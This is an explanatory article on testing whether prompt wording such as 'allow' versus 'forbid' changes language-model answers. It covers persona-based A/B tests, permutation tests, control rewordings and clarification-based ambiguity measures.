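Some market researchers now have a model play many customers and ask each one about a product. Each simulated customer, or persona, has a profile, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) show that the usual significance tests can fail badly on data collected this way. Because phrasing affects the answers, a careful researcher gives every persona several paraphrases of each message and averages the results.

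The sign test counts how many personas lean towards each message and assumes that the personas are independent. With 50 personas, a result is significant at the 5% level if at least 33 lean the same way. But all the personas get the same paraphrases. If one phrase happens to make the model more likely to say yes, it can shift most of the personas the same way, and the test then counts the effect of that one phrase dozens of times.

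To measure the error, Helm and Priebe gave 100 personas 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" on ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families. They asked whether each persona would be interested in buying the product, then divided the paraphrases into two sets and tested for a difference between them. Both sets described the same product, so a valid test should find a difference only about 5% of the time. In trials with 50 personas, the sign test found one between 31% and 72% of the time on nine of the models; the tenth model's answer was always yes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each persona's preference, also finds a difference too often.

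Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, not the persona, as the unit. The researcher pairs each paraphrase of one message with a paraphrase of the other and, for each pair, averages the difference in "yes" answers over all personas and repeats. The researcher then tests the mean of these differences. If the messages are equivalent, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so a computer repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences and recalculates the mean. The p-value is the share of these recalculated means that lie at least as far from zero as the real one.

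In the same trials, the permutation test found a false difference only 2% to 8% of the time. Adding paraphrases helped detect differences more than adding repeats did. With 50 personas and Qwen's 32B model, asking 20 paraphrases five times each revealed a difference between sneakers and boots in 90% of trials, compared with only 29% for five paraphrases asked 20 times each.

Even the 29% is too high. Five differences have only 32 patterns of signs, and at least two of these give a mean as far from zero as the observed mean. An exact p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, so any rejection at the 5% level is due to chance in which patterns were drawn. Testing at that level requires at least six paraphrases.

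The paper's proof that the sign test fails also has a gap. The printed model gives matching paraphrases of the two messages the same shift, so the shift would cancel when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The sneaker trials don't depend on this proof because they compared different paraphrases, whose shifts do not cancel.

To apply the test to "allow" and "forbid", a researcher could write six or more pairs of phrasings for the scooter question and count each pair as one observation. A claim about the two verbs in general would need many different questions, each counted as one observation. Tjuatja and colleagues did this when they tested the average shift over 40 question pairs, so they did not treat 50 outputs as answers from 50 people.

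### Eight checks on a changed answer

The checks in the table help to find out why the verb changes the answers. Most of them come from survey research.

| Check | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Repeat the identical wording | How often answers differ by chance |
| Use control rewordings, such as typos or swapped option letters | How often an irrelevant change to the text alters the answer |
| Put the same pair of wordings to people in a split ballot | Whether the change of verb also shifts people's answers |
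| Add the same definition to both wordings | Whether fixing the sense of the words makes the answers agree |
| Add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to both wordings | Whether extra text alone has the same effect as the definition |
| Correlate the answers across questions, corrected for random error | Whether the model ranks policies in the same order under both verbs |
| Ask the model what the question meant | Which readings are worth testing with a definition |
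| Ask factual questions in both wordings | Whether one wording causes mistakes |

A single control rewording is not enough. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again about "R.A. Fisher". Of the 168,700 outputs for each version, 87.0% were "yes" without the full stops and 94.8% with them. The article also gives the second question as whether he was "a great man", so the meaning may have changed too. With that many outputs, almost any difference will be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

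Acharyya and his co-authors instead compare a new wording with a set of harmless ones. They reject equivalence only when the new wording's share of "yes" answers clearly differs from the share for every wording in the set. If the harmless wordings get between 87% and 95% "yes" answers, a new wording that gets 92% is unremarkable.

Someone still has to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning. Helm and Priebe's paraphrases for sneakers include "running shoes", which some shoppers would consider a different product. If control rewordings change the meaning, the baseline will be too high, and a real effect of the verb may look like ordinary brittleness.

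### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 200 questions about city policies, each with an "allow" version and a "forbid" version. A model answers each version in a new conversation, and the researcher reverses the "forbid" answers so that "yes" always favours the activity. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differ in three invented cases.

| Answers compared | Ambiguous wording | Brittle model | Model steadied by extra text |
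|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording twice | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| One wording and its control rewording | 5% | 16% | 15% |
| "Allow" and "forbid" | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| "Allow" and "forbid", both with a definition | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| "Allow" and "forbid", both with an irrelevant sentence | 17% | 17% | 8% |

In the ambiguous case, repeats differ 4% of the time, which leaves 14 of the 18 points to explain. Adding the definition reduces those 14 points to 3, while adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length reduces them only to 13, so the definition's content must account for most of the reduction. Control rewordings hardly affect the answers, so the model is not unusually sensitive to phrasing in general. Most likely, "allow" or "forbid" had more than one sense, and the definition settled which one applied. The last 3 points could come from brittleness or from an ambiguity that the definition did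 not cover.

The rates of 7% and 17% correspond to 14 and 34 questions out of 200. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 questions, the margin would be nearly 13 points, and the researcher could not draw this conclusion.

Repeats rarely differ, so most of the excess must come from questions that the model almost always answers one way under one verb and the opposite way under the other. About one question in seven fits this pattern.

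In the brittle case, the definition removes only 2 points. Control rewordings that keep the verb change 16% of answers, so replacing "allow" with "forbid" changes only slightly more answers than adding a few typos does. The verb may still have some effect of its own, but most of the changes can be explained without ambiguity.

The last case shows why the irrelevant sentence matters. The definition reduces disagreement to 7%, as in the ambiguous case, but the irrelevant sentence reduces it almost as much. A researcher who had tested only the definition would have attributed the disagreement to the wording, although any additional text would have made the model's answers more consistent.

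Suppose instead that repeats differed 17% of the time. The verb would then add only 1 point, and the main finding would be that the model had no settled answer to many of the questions. Even so, changing the verb could have shifted the percentages by 10 points on every question, because a shift of that size adds only 0.10², or 0.01, to the rate of differing answers.

The researcher should also repeat each wording with the definition included. A definition can make a model more certain, so the answers given with it need their own baseline.

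### When a definition supplies the answer

A definition might make the model's answers agree without resolving any ambiguity. As with people, it may introduce a new consideration, such as police fines for riders, that makes one answer more likely under both wordings. A definition that makes the verbs exact opposites also gives the model a rule for answering consistently, whether or not either sense influenced its original answers.

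Giving the model two different definitions of "allow", as a survey could do with different groups, helps to test whether the word's ambiguity explains the changes in its answers. One definition could say that the city allows an activity if it has no rule against it, and the other that the city allows an activity only if it issues permits for it. In both, "forbid" would mean the opposite of "allow". If the model favours the same activities under both definitions, this kind of ambiguity can't explain the original changes, but if it favours different ones, it could.

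A stricter test uses the questions on which the model originally changed its answer. If it had used the permit sense for "allow" and the no-rule sense for "forbid", its original "allow" answers should match its answers under the permit definition, and its original "forbid" answers should match its answers under the no-rule definition. If a definition merely pushed the model towards one answer, we would not expect both matches.

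Extra text can also help by explaining how to respond. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that described the task and listed the possible answers. On a multiple-choice exam, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44% to 57%, and the standard deviation between prompts fell from 14 points to 0.6. On a news classification task, however, the fuller prompts often did worse.

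Pecher's team then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The type of prompt barely changed what the probes could recover, and its effects appeared mainly in the last layers, just before the output. This resembles response mapping, where people reach the same judgement but express it differently. The evidence comes from older Llama models and from tasks with correct answers, so it may not hold for opinion questions. The result still suggests another control, in which the added sentence repeats the instruction to answer yes or no.

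If a definition has no effect, the model may have failed to use it, so the model is not necessarily brittle. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that spelling out every requirement of a task does not consistently improve results, partly because models have limited ability to follow instructions. A researcher can check whether the model uses the definition by asking questions whose answers follow directly from it, such as whether a city that issues no scooter permits allows scooters.

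### Generating the clarifications automatically

Hand-written definitions work only if the researcher thinks of the right senses. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a model write the clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might say that the country is the US. The model under test answers the question with each clarification added, and the researchers divide its uncertainty into two parts:

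total uncertainty = uncertainty due to the choice of clarification + average uncertainty within each clarification

Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty as entropy, and the same measure can show how much of that uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question. Suppose "allow" has two equally likely readings and the model says yes half the time overall. Its total entropy is then 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. If it says yes 90% of the time under one reading and 10% under the other, the entropy within each reading is 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the choice of reading. If it says yes half the time under both readings, none of the entropy comes from the choice of reading, so clarifying the question would not reduce it.

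Hou and colleagues tested whether this measure could identify ambiguous questions. Their main score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen ambiguous question as more ambiguous than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50%. On 200 factual questions put to GPT-3.5, the method scored 72%, while asking the model directly about ambiguity scored 55%. With correct clarifications supplied from the dataset, the method scored 90%, so its weakest step was finding the right clarifications.

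In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's answers can distort such a measure of ambiguity in both directions. A model that knows little may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A brittle model may answer differently even when two clarifications have the same meaning, which makes the question seem ambiguous. In one experiment, Nahum's team kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On the factual questions, smaller models lowered the method's accuracy by up to 4.2 points, although the questions were equally ambiguous for every model.

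Their alternative groups clarifications that mean the same thing, then measures how many distinct interpretations there are and how evenly the clarifications are spread across them, without using the answers. Across three datasets and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 63% on average, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers. Both scores are much closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

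The number of interpretations also can't explain a changed answer by itself. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. If it is, this ambiguity cannot have changed the answer. To attribute a change to ambiguity, a researcher needs evidence that the question has several reasonable readings and that the answers follow them.

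Another method confuses ambiguity with brittleness. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measure "input ambiguity" by how much a model's answers vary across five paraphrases with the same meaning. One of their examples, which scores 0.72, asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The date and country leave little room for a second reading. If answers vary across faithful paraphrases of such a question, the cause is more likely to be brittleness or poor knowledge, and a clarifying question would not help.

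*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) extends Hou's approach by attributing the ambiguity to separate parts of the input. For the scooter question, such a method might show that "pavements" added more ambiguity than "allow". However, Hou's and Nahum's teams tested their methods on factual questions, instructions, images and database queries. They did not test whether a model can list the reasonable senses of "allow" in an opinion question.

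### Correlations, explanations and facts

Holleman's correlations compared people who answered the same questions. With a single model, the correlation has to be calculated across questions instead. It shows whether the policies the model most favours under "allow" are also those it most favours under "forbid".

The correction for random error depends on whether reliability is estimated from repeats of the same wording or from rewordings. With 50 outputs per question, the percentages contain little chance variation, and their reliability across repeats might be 0.97. If the "allow" and "forbid" answers correlate at 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.72, and the two questions appear to measure different things. But suppose the answers to each question correlate at only 0.72 with answers to a control rewording that keeps the verb. Using 0.72 as the reliability gives a corrected correlation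 of 0.97, which would mean that changing the verb affects the ranking hardly more than the control rewordings do.

A high corrected correlation does not rule out a strong preference for one option letter, because that preference can shift the answers to every question by a similar amount. Kang recommends swapping the labels and checking that the answers have some spread before interpreting them further. If nearly every answer is certain, the correlation's maximum possible value is also low, as it is for yes/no questions in surveys.

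A researcher can easily ask the model how it interpreted the question, but its explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the answer. If the researcher asks in the same conversation, the model can generate an explanation that fits the answer it already gave. In a new conversation, the explanation is about a different output.

When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, models scored between 52% and 67% in Nahum and colleagues' tests, and were generally less accurate than methods that generated clarifications. These tests measured whether models can recognise an ambiguous question, not whether they accurately describe how they interpreted it. A researcher can test a model's account of its interpretation by turning it into a definition. If the account defines "allow" as "issue permits", adding that definition in a new conversation should leave the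 answer unchanged, while a rival definition should sometimes change it.

Factual questions have correct answers, so they can help show whether a model mishandles the verbs "allow" and "forbid". A researcher could describe a set of local rules, then ask whether they allow cycling in a park or whether they forbid it. If the model answers correctly with only one of the verbs, it has a problem with the wording that is unrelated to opinions. If it answers correctly with both, its changed answers on opinion questions probably don't come from mishandling the verbs, though looking up a rule may be easier than weighing a policy.

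Consistency alone is not a sign of correctness. Taparia and colleagues found that variation across paraphrases helped identify Gemma 3 27B's mistakes on trivia questions, scoring 76% where guessing would score 50%. On school mathematics problems the score was 33%, so greater variation was, if anything, a sign that the answer was right.

### What a human split ballot can establish

It makes sense to compare a model with people, because whether a question is ambiguous depends on what competent readers could reasonably understand it to mean. But a model's answers aren't correct just because wording affects them the way it affects people's. In Schuman and Presser's crime experiment, many people would apparently have agreed with both of two opposite statements. A model that did the same would resemble them, but its answers would be no better.

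Whether a model should reproduce the gap that wording produces in human answers depends on what the model is for. A pollster who uses a model to predict survey results would want it to show the gap between "forbid" and "allow". A council that asks for advice on scooters would want the same recommendation whichever verb it used, unless the verbs described different policies.

A model and human respondents can show the same gap between two wordings for different reasons. People may avoid "yes, forbid" because it sounds extreme, while a model may be biased toward option B. The size and direction of an effect can also vary between models. In Helm and Priebe's survey, Mistral's 8B model preferred sneakers and Qwen's preferred boots, so a match with people might depend on which model the researcher happened to choose.

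If people show no gap between the wordings and the model shows a large one, brittleness becomes a more likely explanation. However, an effect on people could have been hidden by a small sample or by misreadings that cancelled each other out.

The most informative human test would vary the definition as well as the verb. Four random groups would get "allow" or "forbid", each with or without the definition. With 500 people in each group, the estimated change in the gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect a definition that reduces a 20-point gap to 5. If the definition closes the gap for both people and the model, that is independent evidence that the wording is ambiguous. If it closes only the model's gap, either the model distinguished between senses that most people don't, or the definition supplied the model's answer.
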